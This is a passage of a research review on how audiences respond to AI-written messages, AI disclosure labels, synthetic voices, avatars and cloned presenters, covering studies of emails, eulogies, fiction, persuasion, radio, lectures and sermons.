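The evidence most closely fits a finance director's quarterly update, because researchers have tested work emails. JT lost little or no trust by using AI to refine an email, and Cardon says employees tolerate routine messages written by AI. The same may hold for a spoken update, but this is an inference, and listeners there can also ask why costs have risen. If AI produced the director's explanation, the doubts about expertise reported in the Japanese study become more relevant.

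Most updates also contain something more personal, such as thanks to the staff or news of redundancies. Cardon and Coman tested congratulations, though only in writing, and found that heavy AI use made the sender seem much less sincere. The director could reasonably let AI summarise the sales figures but should probably write the thanks herself. News of redundancies is likely to be at least as sensitive, but that is a further inference.

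The evidence on campaign speeches is less consistent. Pew's respondents reacted badly, but they were imagining a candidate who had used AI to write the speech, not just edit it. In the Japanese study, persuasive texts lost about as much trust as descriptive ones, but Cardon lists persuasive writing among the messages for which employees judge AI use more harshly. JT's message argued for a position, as a campaign speech does, and AI help reduced trust only when the message appeared on social media.

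If voters hear a campaign speech mainly as a statement of the candidate's beliefs, it resembles JT's post more than the email. This is an inference from written messages about remote work, a much less divisive subject than most elections. If it is right, even help with wording could reduce trust in a candidate somewhat, and asking AI which policies to support would probably reduce it more. Voters may be more tolerant of AI use when a local candidate explains a detailed flood-defence plan than when she tells them why she entered politics, though nobody has compared the two.

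The evidence on eulogies comes from vows, apologies and letters to friends, where even open and limited use of AI often made people seem less caring or authentic. Blashki's objection to AI-written eulogies fits these results, but the comparison isn't exact. Someone who apologises or makes a vow speaks to the person they owe it to, whereas mourners listen to a speech about someone else. They might resent a generated tribute on the dead person's behalf, or forgive a grieving son for using one. His voice may also show his grief in a way a written message can't.

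AI may also help people say something they would otherwise find too hard. *PeerPen* (2026) describes 15 people who used an AI writing tool to answer posts in online mental health communities. The tool eased some of the mental and emotional strain of replying, but they wanted to decide for themselves what to say and how to say it, and they worried about seeming inauthentic. A widower could tell a chatbot his memories, ask it to suggest an order for them and then write the sentences himself. The result for limited AI use in apologies suggests that mourners might accept this, but that result came from imagined conflicts between colleagues.

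## Whether audiences are still moved, persuaded and taught

A listener can think less of a speaker and still laugh at her jokes, accept her argument or remember her figures. Most experiments on AI use measure only how people rate the speaker or the text, so they can't show whether this happens. Fewer have tested whether people enjoy a story, change their minds or believe a claim, and nearly all of those used written texts by strangers.

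### Fiction and poetry

Raj, Berg and Seamans found in their 16 experiments that AI labels lowered readers' ratings of poems and stories. The *Online Appendix* to *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* describes how they tried to change this. They made the characters people, animals, aliens or robots, asked some readers to judge artistry and others objective quality, and in several experiments gave the AI a name and a gender. Berg said in Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* that "nothing reliably reduced the bias."

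ChatGPT had written the texts for 15 of the experiments, so readers might have been reacting to mediocre writing that the label helped them notice. The last experiment used five human-written stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition. Its 1,572 readers still rated the stories 0.393 points less appealing on the researchers' scale when they believed AI had written them, and 0.390 points less appealing when they believed a person had written them using AI. However, the second label didn't say how much the AI had done, and readers may have assumed it had done most of the work.

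People who give AI fiction lower ratings may not avoid reading it. In one of the experiments, 864 readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece, and the AI label made no significant difference to how many did. But that experiment found only weak signs that the label lowered ratings, so it is a poor test of whether people act on their stated dislike.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author. They had an AI model write two cheerful stories set in summer, each about 200 words long. Each participant read one story with an author line naming a human or an AI, or with no author line. The table gives the results for the 254 people who remembered the author line and understood the story.

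| | Human author named | No author line | AI author named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.37 | 4.52 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 4.81 | 4.88 |
| Estimated time spent writing (minutes) | 148 | 75 | 6 |

This seems to contradict the larger set of experiments, which found an average fall of 6.2 per cent. The same percentage fall from Todasco and Cesare's human-author rating would be about 0.29 points:

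0.062 × 4.72 ≈ 0.29

The study found a fall of 0.20 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.64 to a rise of about 0.24. This is consistent with both no penalty and the usual penalty. The story with no author line did worst, which suggests that chance played a large part.

Readers who saw the AI label thought the story had taken six minutes to write instead of nearly two and a half hours, yet they enjoyed it almost as much. If enjoyment depended heavily on how much effort readers thought the author had made, they should have enjoyed it much less. Readers who guessed a longer writing time tended to enjoy the story more (a correlation of 0.29), but they may have guessed a longer time because they liked the story.

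Readers also differed in ways the averages did not show. Those who liked AI were much more willing to recommend an AI-labelled story than those who disliked AI, while attitudes to AI mattered less for a story with a human author. A speaker who tells an audience that AI wrote her comic monologue may therefore please some listeners and annoy others, even if the average reaction barely changes.

### Stories that claim to be true

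A speaker who says "I grew up by the sea" is claiming that she did, whereas readers of a short story don't expect such a line to be true of its author. AI use can make the speaker's claim false, or leave listeners unsure whether it is true.

Writing in the first person doesn't seem, by itself, to make much difference to how much an AI label harms a text. In two of the 16 experiments on creative writing, some readers saw a first-person text and others a third-person one. The second experiment, with 2,753 participants, used stories that were identical apart from this change. Across the two, the AI label did not reliably do more harm to first-person texts, but readers had no reason to think that the events had happened to anyone.

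The evidence on personal stories is clearer. In *Empathy Toward AI Versus Human Experiences*, 985 people each wrote a story from their own lives and then rated their empathy towards other stories, some by people and some by AI. They felt more empathy for the human stories, and the difference was small when they didn't know who had written them (d = 0.24) and medium-sized when they did (d = 0.60). The smaller difference reflects the texts themselves, and much of the increase probably comes from knowing the author. Participants also said they were more willing to empathise with an AI story when the researchers were open about its origin, so openness seems to have helped somewhat, although participants still felt more empathy for the human stories.

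During a dispute over school boundaries, a US district with about 50,000 students collected thousands of comments on plans to redraw them. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used AI to combine several people's comments into short stories, each told by a single first-person narrator. They produced 124 stories for the district, and people reviewed them before publication. Readers learned afterwards how the stories had been made.

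The researchers also ran an experiment with 198 parents from outside the district. Three groups read AI-written stories that stressed experiences, opinions or a mix of the two. A control group read real comments with minimal editing. After each of four stories, participants rated their trust in the voices behind it from 1 to 5. They learned only at the end whether AI had written the stories.

Until then, the AI stories did well. Readers trusted stories about experiences more (3.64) than stories about opinions (3.26). In a further analysis, they rated the stories about experiences about 0.35 points higher than the real comments, perhaps because the AI had kept the vivid scenes and left out the rambling. When the researchers asked directly, 48 per cent of those who had read the mixed stories suspected AI, as did 39 per cent for experiences, 33 per cent for opinions and 28 per cent of the control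 group, who had read real people's words.

Reactions varied widely when participants learned where the stories came from. Many said it changed nothing because the stories still sounded like views real parents hold. Others were upset, especially those who had read about experiences. One wrote, "I feel I have been scammed." A reader of the mixed stories said, "I no longer value what I read." Another took a middle position and now saw the stories as "examples instead of real parent experiences". In the control group, several people valued the comments more after learning that real parents had written them. Participants didn't rate the stories again, so their responses show that some people lost trust but not how much trust fell on average.

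People from the district itself were calmer. Overney and colleagues interviewed 21 of them and explained partway through how AI had been used to make the stories. Only five criticised the use of AI, all mildly. Many thought it was a sensible way to handle so many comments and liked that people had checked the results. They also benefited from the stories, which showed them what their neighbours thought. However, they were speaking to a researcher involved in the project, while the parents in the experiment typed their answers anonymously. Some still disliked the invented narrator, including one who said, "We've just created an avatar parent."

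Each story linked to the comments behind it, and some interviewees found the comments more authentic than the story. But visitors to the public website opened them in only 12 per cent of sessions. The researchers assessed a sample of 20 AI-generated stories and judged the citations accurate only 55 per cent of the time. The links may have reassured people who never checked them.

A superintendent could use such a story honestly in a speech by saying that it combined what several parents had told the district. If she said that one mother had told it to her, that would be false, even if every detail came from a real comment.

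### Advice and comfort

Presenters also try to make listeners feel understood. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) tested this with written advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. They used the 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4 that earlier readers had found most human. In their first experiment, 641 participants rated how satisfied they would be with the advice, from 1 to 5.

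| | Participants believed people wrote it | Participants believed AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that people wrote | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Advice that GPT-4 wrote | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Who actually wrote the advice affected its ratings more than the label did. GPT-4's advice labelled as AI-written scored higher than human advice labelled as human-written. The AI label seemed to lower ratings by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but this effect did not meet the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance. They excluded 288 people who couldn't recall their instructions, which included what they had read about the author.

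GPT-4's texts also scored higher on whether the author recognised the friend's feelings and wanted to help, but not on whether the author seemed to have felt similar emotions or been in a similar situation. Even so, participants who believed AI had written the advice gave average ratings slightly above the midpoint on that last question. Few of them can have believed that AI had experienced a break-up, so they may have been judging how the words sounded.

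The participants in Festor and colleagues' experiment read advice meant for somebody else. Festor and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which people shared their own emotional experiences and received a reply. People perceived less empathy in the reply when they believed AI had written it, and they were willing to wait longer for a human reply even when they could have had an AI reply immediately. Someone in distress may want another person's attention as well as good advice. Mourners at a funeral are probably more like Rubin's participants than Festor's, though neither experiment involved a speech.

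### Changing people's minds

AI labels seem to do less harm to arguments about policy. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues recruited 1,725 Americans in July 2024 and analysed the answers of the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it and then rated their support again. The policies concerned geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose these topics because few people had firm views on them, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025).

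GPT-4o wrote all the messages. One group read that an expert AI model had written them, another read that a policy expert had, and a third read nothing about authorship. Most people believed the label they were given (95 per cent in the AI group and 89 per cent in the policy expert group).

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It rose about as much with the AI label as with no label, with an estimated difference of 0.11 points in favour of the AI label. The labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

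The experiment does not rule out a modest penalty for the AI label. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the comparison with the human label runs from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80, so the AI label could have reduced the average shift of 9.74 points by nearly a third. Among participants who believed their label, the estimated loss grew to 1.82 points and was close to statistical significance. Older participants also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The average shift may itself be too high, because some participants may have moved their answers in the direction they thought the researchers wanted, and no group read an unrelated message for comparison. That would affect all three groups, so it doesn't explain the lack of difference between them.

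None of these messages had a named speaker, so nobody's reputation was at stake. The labels described the human author only as "a policy expert". They called the AI an expert too, which may have reassured people. Gallegos and colleagues also chose a style based on evidence and expert opinion, and they expect a larger penalty for more personal, human-sounding appeals. If a senator read out one of these messages, listeners would also consider her record and motives, and they might judge those differently if they knew AI had written the message.

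In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) reached a similar conclusion about persuasion with a better sample. Their 3,861 British adults came from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. They showed everyone a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work. About half saw a line at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article.

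| Outcome | Change with the AI label | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of the article | −0.16 | 5 points |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | −0.10 | 4 points |
| Support for the policy | −0.02 | 5 points |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | −0.01 | 5 points |

The first two changes were statistically significant and the last two were not. Readers thought the article was slightly less accurate but supported the policy about as much as everyone else. Whether the article praised the policy or gave both sides made no clear difference to these results. Support for a basic income probably depends on political values that one article can't shift much, with or without a label. Gallegos's result is therefore stronger evidence on persuasion, because her participants did change their minds.

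The small loss of interest could matter to someone who speaks often. A listener who still agrees with a campaigner but no longer wants to hear more may skip her next talk, and an experiment with only one article would not detect that.

Wang and colleagues also gave half of the participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The published estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Many people in Britain knew little about the technology in mid-2024, so part of the drop may have come from surprise.

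Ratings of quality are a poor guide to persuasion. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) reports that disclosing AI help lowered the average quality ratings of argumentative essays and stories, especially when AI had produced new content. But a reader can rate an essay lower for this and still agree with it. Greater trust does not always make a message more persuasive, either. In the school experiment, stories about experiences earned more trust than stories about opinions, but they did not change parents' views on diversity in schools any more than the others did.

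### Believing true and false claims

The experiment with 433 people that The Debrief covered suggests that labeling content as AI-generated doesn't help people tell good information from bad. Participants in China read eight health posts in the style of the social media site Weibo, four accurate and four false, all written by GPT-4. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

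The warning lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. People with more negative attitudes to AI marked the accurate posts down further. The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, but also as cold, which makes good explanations less believable.

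A simpler explanation is that the warning made people less sure of their own judgement, so they rated both true and false posts closer to the middle of the scale. The ratings had room to move that way because the researchers had picked true posts that earlier readers found believable and false ones that they found doubtful. Under either explanation, the warning made true and false posts harder to tell apart.

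The result may not apply to a speaker who mentions her AI use openly. The word "detected" suggests that someone had tried to hide the AI use, and the posts had no visible author. The experiment also covered only two health topics. Still, a doctor who gives accurate advice in a talk has some reason to expect an AI label to make it slightly less believable. In the CDC experiment, early disclosure also slightly reduced how much readers learned.

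### Trusting the speaker and accepting the message

These results make more sense if we distinguish between accepting a conclusion because the reasons are good and accepting it because the speaker says it is true. Only the second depends directly on trust in the speaker.

A councillor who wants a new crossing outside a school might quote the council's published traffic counts, then say that she saw a lorry mount the pavement there last month. Anyone can check the counts, and they support the crossing just as well if a chatbot found them, but her audience has to take her word about the lorry.

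Suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that the incident did or didn't happen. He believes that the councillor, speaking for herself, would tell the story 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. After hearing it, he should put the chance that it happened at 90 per cent. Then he learns that a chatbot drafted the speech. He now thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot supplied the story, and that it would have done so half the time whether or not anything had happened:

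(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / [(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5)] = 0.7

His confidence in the story falls from 90 to 70 per cent, but the traffic counts are as convincing as before. If the counts persuaded him, he can think less of the councillor and still vote for the crossing.

In practice, the two ways of being convinced overlap. Few listeners check figures, and readers in Gallegos's experiment mostly had to take the evidence and experts quoted in the messages on trust. Even so, the AI label had little effect. Readers may have thought an expert AI was reliable about facts, or found the reasoning plausible enough not to worry about who wrote it.

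People also forget where they heard things. When Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again four weeks after the 1951 experiment, the trusted sources no longer had an advantage in changing opinions. The students still remembered much of the content but didn't connect it as closely with its source. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, though later studies have found it only under certain conditions. An audience might similarly remember a speaker's argument longer than her remark about ChatGPT. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 43 of the original 300 participants couldn't correctly recall the author line minutes after reading it.

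Audiences probably can't separate the message from the speaker when the speaker is their reason to accept it. Testimony is the clearest case. A survivor who describes an accident asks listeners to believe her because she was there, and good writing can't replace that. If AI added details to make the scene more vivid, listeners can't tell which parts she remembers.

People decide whether to forgive partly by judging whether the person apologising is sorry, so doubts about sincerity directly affect forgiveness. That may be why AI help with apologies made people less willing to forgive in Glikson and Asscher's experiments.

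Promises are a less clear-cut case. If a mayor reads out a chatbot's pledge to keep the library open, she has still made the pledge and voters can hold her to it, just as a contract binds someone whose lawyer wrote it. But they may reasonably doubt that she thought about the cost first, and a signed budget would reassure them more than a better-written speech.

Appeals for loyalty give the audience even less to check. A party leader who asks members to stand by her through a bad year is asking them to trust her judgement in situations nobody can yet describe. If they learn that she had a chatbot write the appeal, they have a reason to doubt the commitment she is asking them to return. None of these experiments tested such an appeal, and the finding that anonymous policy messages remain persuasive when labelled as AI-generated is weak evidence that hers would.

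## Synthetic voices, avatars and cloned lecturers

A mayor who reads out a chatbot's speech still stands in front of her voters, who can watch her face and question her afterwards. If she sends a synthetic presenter instead, they may never meet her, and they lose her attention and the chance of a reply from her. An almost human face may also make them uneasy, an effect now known as the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori described in 1970.

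Cloning adds the problem of impersonation, because a voice or face may belong to somebody who never agreed to its use. Even if the person did agree, the clone can say things they have never thought. Most studies of synthetic presenters mix several of these problems, and some also change the script.

### Voices on the radio

Radio is the simplest case to study because listeners don't expect to see a face. Crowd React Media, part of the Harker Bos Group, ran a blind test in May and June 2026 and released the results in July. According to Radio Ink's *Study*, 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45 heard two short scripts, a promotion for a petrol-card giveaway and a reminder about Mother's Day. Half heard the professional voice actor Neil Wilson and half heard an AI voice read the same words, without knowing in advance which kind of voice they would get.

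| | Heard the actor (%) | Heard the AI voice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the voice was human | 59 | 55 |
| Liked the first clip overall | 60 | 61 |
| Found the voice funny | 33 | 26 |
| Felt more favourable after learning the source | 48 | 25 |
| Felt less favourable after learning the source | 4 | 20 |

Listeners could barely tell the voices apart, if at all. With about 660 people in each group, the four-point difference in the first row has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 9 points, which includes zero. The voices also scored within a few points of each other on credibility, authenticity and likability. The actor did reliably better only on humour, in a promotion that Radio Online's *Study* says was built around a joke.

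The groups reacted very differently once they learned which voice they had heard. But learning that the voice was AI didn't lower people's opinion of the clip on balance, since slightly more felt better about it than felt worse. Most of the gap between the groups came from people who were pleased to learn they had heard a real person.

Zhu and Molnar found something different with emails. Readers who knew nothing about authorship already gave the sender full credit for writing them. The radio listeners had probably begun to wonder whether the voice was human because the survey asked them to judge it. One listener, who was glad to hear it was a live person, wrote, "I wasn't sure if it was AI at first." Nobody asks listeners to judge this during an ordinary broadcast, so a station might gain less by announcing that its voices are human and lose more by admitting that they aren't.

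Those who disliked the AI voice mostly objected because of trust rather than sound quality. One felt that the station was "lying to listeners" and no longer wanted to tune in. Others were impressed, and some accepted AI for commercials and short announcements but not as a replacement for a presenter. When Crowd React asked everyone how they would feel about a station that used AI voices, 33 per cent said they would think less of it, 21 per cent said they would think more of it and 47 per cent said it would make no difference.

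The test isolates the voice well, but it provides little evidence about presenters. Listeners know that an actor reading out a petrol-card promotion isn't expressing his own feelings. Many people are more attached to the host of a favourite podcast. When Edison Research asked weekly podcast listeners how they would feel if such a host started using an AI-generated version to host the show, 66 per cent reacted negatively, according to TALKERS's *Edison* (2026). About a third said they would feel deceived, a third upset, and 28 per cent betrayed.

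The host in that question has chosen to use the clone, so impersonation can't explain the reaction. The question didn't say whether the host would tell anyone, so some respondents may have imagined finding out by accident, which would explain the word "deceived" better than an openly announced change would. They were also predicting their feelings, as Pew's respondents were when asked about the candidate's speech.

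A few radio stations have tried AI clones or invented presenters on air. In April 2023 the Swiss public station Couleur 3 broadcast for 13 hours with the cloned voices of five of its presenters, and reminded listeners every 20 minutes that AI was in charge (Fortune (2023)). The head of the station said afterwards that people could still feel whether they were listening to a human, "at least for now" (Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station*). By May 2026 people probably could no longer tell, at least with short clips. That month the Belgian station TOPradio put an AI presenter called Annelies Impe on air for six hours, and early responses suggested that many listeners didn't notice immediately (RedTech).

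This makes surveys of what people have heard hard to interpret. Coats (2026) reports in *Study* that only 10 per cent of recent AM/FM listeners said they had come across fully AI-generated content on the radio, the lowest figure for any of 17 media. Radio may use less AI than other media, but listeners can only report the AI they noticed.

Detection also depends on the voice and the question. Azerion, an advertising platform, commissioned a test with 3,000 people in the UK. PPC Land reports that 37 per cent mistook AI voices in advertisements for human ones, compared with 55 per cent in Crowd React's test.

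Broadcasters disagree about AI presenters, and each side has a commercial interest in its position. iHeartMedia bans them under the slogan "Guaranteed Human" and cites its own research that 90 per cent of consumers want media made by real humans. Entravision gave a Los Angeles host an AI co-host called Coyotec and credited the pairing with a 75 per cent rise in weekly audience among Hispanic men aged 25 to 54. That rise covers one month and one demographic group, so it could easily have other causes.

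Audiobook listeners, who expect a performance of someone else's words, seem to care little about the voice in blind tests. *Who cares about artificial intelligence?* reports only minute differences between AI voices and professional actors in an experiment where audiobook listeners judged literary excerpts. In another test, 1,005 fiction listeners even preferred the AI version, according to SSRS. An AI audiobook company commissioned that test, and its productions used several voices, so listeners may have liked the larger cast more than the AI.

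### Feeling cheated by a voice

An Australian report from August 2026 had much more negative findings than the radio test. Phoebe Matich, Jean Burgess and Michael Richardson, of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, asked 61 people about their experiences of AI voices in the media. *New research reveals Australians’ concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (Nickels, 2026) describes largely negative attitudes among the participants. Many had felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised that a voice was artificial.

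Participants worried most about AI that misrepresents real people and events, and one feared this could affect social cohesion. AI use in factual content bothered them more than in fiction or lifestyle programmes. Some doubted that an AI voice could convey emotion and meaning the way a human voice does. Matich said participants wanted to feel they were "learning real things from real people".

The researchers recruited through an open invitation from the ADM+S Centre, which probably attracted people who already had strong feelings about the subject. They call the survey a pilot and say it doesn't represent Australians in general. It can't show how common these feelings are, so 61 volunteers who remember feeling cheated don't contradict 1,326 listeners who were mostly indifferent.

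The two studies also covered different situations. Crowd React's listeners heard a harmless promotion and learned the truth from the researchers a few minutes later. The Australians recalled voices they had heard in everyday life and found out about on their own, which is closer to exposure than to disclosure. Their answers also cover deepfakes and undisclosed narration together, and a participant who fears forged recordings of politicians may not mind a synthetic voice reading the weather.

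### Lectures by avatar

Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos*, tested what happens when AI produces a whole lecture. During the pandemic, the team at ETH Zurich had recorded short videos on operations management. In spring 2023 they remade four of them with AI. ChatGPT wrote the scripts, image generators made the pictures, and Movio turned one photograph of each teacher into a talking replica with an AI voice. People checked and assembled the results. Each AI video took about three to four hours to make, compared with 16 to 28 hours for each original.

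The 447 participants, recruited online in the United States, each watched four videos, alternating between human-made and AI-made ones. They knew that AI had helped to make some of the videos, but not which ones. After each video, they answered nine questions about it, such as whether it was clear, engaging and well paced. At the end, they took a multiple-choice exam.

Participants rated the human-made videos 4.17 out of 5 and the AI-made ones 4.03. After the researchers adjusted for topic and other factors, the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Exam scores were nearly identical, at 1.24 and 1.23 correct answers out of three for each topic.

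Those equal scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each of the three questions had four possible answers, so guessing throughout would average 0.75 correct, and participants averaged only about half a question more. The researchers did not test what participants knew beforehand. People who said they were familiar with the material did slightly worse than others, which suggests that some answered carelessly, even though the researchers had already dropped more than half of the 955 participants for incomplete answers or failed attention checks. Students working for a grade might have shown a difference that this exam did not detect.

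The results also varied a lot by topic. The table shows how the AI version compared with the human one.

| Topic | Rated experience (1 to 5) | Exam score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5S, a way to organise a workplace | +0.17 | No clear difference |
| Just-in-time production | +0.15 | No clear difference |
| TRIZ, a method for technical problems | −0.30 | −0.14, just short of significance |
| Economic order quantity, a formula for stock | −0.36 | +0.16 |

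People preferred two of the four AI videos, which suggests that a synthetic teacher doesn't bother them in itself. The four topics had different teachers, scripts and pictures, and some of the AI material was probably better than the rest. For example, the image generators sometimes produced pictures of surgery when the team asked for "operations". People most disliked the AI video in the last row, yet they scored higher after watching it.

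None of the nine questions was about trust, sincerity or closeness to the teacher. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs*, a later review by Gazis, Chamalidou and colleagues (2026), says the experiment showed that students felt less social presence and less emotional connection with synthetic videos. Such videos may have that effect, but Netland and colleagues didn't measure it.

In *Video Lectures With AI-Generated Instructors*, students engaged less with an AI-generated instructor than with a human one but performed about as well. They said the AI instructor made them feel distracted, uncomfortable and disconnected, although they could ignore these feelings if the topic interested them or they intended to learn. A better avatar would fix the discomfort if an unconvincing face causes it, but not the disconnection, which seems to come from the absence of a real person.

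The absence of a human may also matter less if the synthetic presenter offers something a human couldn't. Patterson found that students preferred AI videos personalised for them to generic videos of a human lecturer. He warns that novelty may have inflated the result and that preferring a video isn't the same as learning from it. The students could only imagine personalised videos from a human lecturer, so the study compares personalised videos with generic ones as much as AI with a human.

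### A clone that answers questions

Recorded avatars can't take questions. In *Generative Lecture*, Jo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets students interrupt a recorded lecture to ask them. A clone of the instructor answers in the instructor's voice, with new material on the slides, and then the lecture resumes.

Twelve students at the University of Colorado Boulder watched one lecture with this cloned-lecturer system and another in an ordinary video player with quizzes, where they could also search the web or ask ChatGPT. They were more satisfied with the cloned-lecturer system (6.3 against 4.3) and much less frustrated, but they learned no more. Their test scores rose by 48 points out of 100 with the system and by 51 with the ordinary player.

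Students liked feeling that they were still talking to the lecturer and hadn't left the lecture to consult another tool, and one said the avatar's presence made them feel "like I'm not falling behind". But participants also questioned the clone's credibility and sincerity, and small mistakes seemed more serious when something that looked like an instructor made them. One student thought a clone might bring students closer at first but then push them further from the real instructor, because it isn't the instructor.

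That student may have seen effort as a sign of care. A lecturer who stays after class to explain a formula for the third time gives up part of her evening, but her clone can explain it a hundred times without taking up any of her time.

The study can't show how much of the higher satisfaction came from the clone, because the system also highlighted the slides, drew interactive examples and set adaptive quizzes. One student liked the highlighting most. The researchers corrected minor errors in the highlights and examples beforehand, so a class using the system without those corrections would probably see more errors.

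The clone didn't copy the students' own teacher either. Two MIT professors gave the original lectures, but the researchers re-recorded them from the same slides and scripts to avoid using the professors' likenesses. So the study doesn't show whether a clone's mistakes damage trust in the person it copies.

The five university lecturers whom Jo and colleagues interviewed had fears about cloned instructors, and three were uncomfortable with very realistic clones. "It might say something I don't believe in," said one, who thought the instructor looked "possessed by the computer". Another said, "I don't want students to 100% trust the AI answer with my face." They suggested a visible tag or a cartoon version. But four of the five agreed that an instructor's face made the exchange more engaging, so a cartoon would reduce engagement as well as the risk of confusion.

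### Preachers, executives and newsreaders

Some of the few experiments with live talks involve religious audiences. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues published three studies of robot preachers in 2023. At Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons, they surveyed 398 visitors. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, they randomly assigned 239 people to hear a sermon from either a human priest or a humanoid robot called Pepper. In both temples, people found the robot less credible and donated less after hearing it.

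Donations are better evidence than most of the ratings in this field because they cost the listener money. The Kyoto result is less secure because the researchers didn't assign visitors at random. Both temple studies also replaced everything about the preacher at once, so a listener might have given less because a machine can't believe in anything, because its voice was flat, or because the temple seemed to have become a tourist attraction.

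In the third study, which involved no robot, 274 American Christians read a sermon and were told that either a preacher or an AI program had written it. Those who thought an AI had written it found it less credible, so the effect doesn't require a mechanical body. Participants thought the AI was less able to think and feel, which partly explained their reaction. A congregation wants sound doctrine, but also a preacher who believes the message and lives by it, so a more lifelike robot might not help much.

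The closest experiment on executives used text rather than an avatar. Prithwiraj Choudhury, Bart Vanneste and Amirhossein Zohrehvand trained a chatbot on the past messages of Wade Foster, the chief executive of the software company Zapier. Employees who were asked to tell its answers from his were right 59 per cent of the time. They also rated answers as less helpful when they believed the chatbot had written them, even if Foster had. If an executive starts to use a clone, employees may therefore doubt messages she wrote herself.

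Audiences may object to a video avatar because it is synthetic or because the presenter is absent. Employees who gather to hear about redundancies expect the chief executive to tell them in person. If an avatar delivers the news in her exact words, they may resent her absence more than the technology, as they might if she sent a letter or a deputy. To separate these reactions, an experiment would need a comparison group that watches an ordinary recording of her.

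News organisations have good reason to be careful with AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12 per cent of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, although 38 per cent had used generative AI to get information in the past week. Some people therefore use AI for information but are not comfortable with it producing the news on its own.

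But the 12 per cent figure is about news made entirely by AI, with no reporter, editor or human presenter, so it doesn't measure what people think of AI newsreaders alone. People may worry mainly about errors that no one would catch. A synthetic voice that reads a checked bulletin is a much smaller change. Many viewers already accept that human newsreaders read scripts written by others, although they may still expect a newsreader to react if the script contains something absurd.

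### What the studies separate and what they confuse

| Evidence | What changed | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Radio test by Crowd React | The voice, then what listeners knew about it | Little, but it has no face and no familiar host |
| Edison's podcast question | An imagined clone replaces the host | The host's absence and possible concealment |
| Videos by Netland and colleagues | Script, pictures, voice and face | The quality of the material and reactions to the replica |
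| Lectures by Jo and colleagues | A clone plus several study aids | The clone's presence and the convenience of the system |
| Singapore temple | A robot replaces the priest | The robot's looks, voice and lack of belief |

The radio test comes closest to isolating one cause, and it found almost no difference until listeners learned the source. This is some evidence that sounding artificial is no longer the main problem, at least in short clips. The evidence on faces is much thinner. Students' discomfort with an AI instructor could reflect the uncanny valley or ordinary irritation with badly synchronised lips.

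*Talking Slide Avatars* (Wu, 2026) recommends clips of only 10 to 30 seconds, partly because flaws in the animation are less noticeable in short clips. This is a designer's judgement, as Wu tested no audiences. A direct test of the face's effect would give three groups the same AI voice, script and slides, but show one group a realistic face, another a cartoon and the third no face. All three groups would know the same things about the presentation.

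AI-made slides went largely unnoticed in the Finnish programming course, where the instructor still did the explaining. This suggests that the drop in ratings for AI lectures may have more to do with who delivers them than with who designs the slides, but the two studies differ too much for a firm comparison.

### A clone with its owner's consent

Consent to being cloned can mean very different things. Suppose the head teacher who has to close her school makes a clone of herself. She might write the announcement, let the clone read it, and watch the video before it goes out. Parents would miss seeing her in person, but every word would be hers, and they could hold her to it. If she told them about the clone, they might react much as they would to a recorded message.

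She might also let the clone answer parents' questions through the night, using her face and voice to say sentences she had never seen. If it assured a father that his son would get a place at the nearest school, he would reasonably think she had promised it. She would have let the clone speak for her without knowing what it said, which is what made the Colorado lecturers uneasy. Apologizing the next morning might only make matters worse, since she would have to explain that she hadn't been there when she seemed to be.

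An impersonator also acts without her permission. If a prankster clones her voice and cancels the last week of term, she has broken no agreement with the parents, and they have no good reason to trust her less. They may do so anyway, or they may stop trusting recordings. Fakes are harder to recognise if she also uses an authorised clone. If parents know that she never uses one, they can assume an artificial-sounding message is probably fake, but once she does, they can't tell from the sound whether she approved it.

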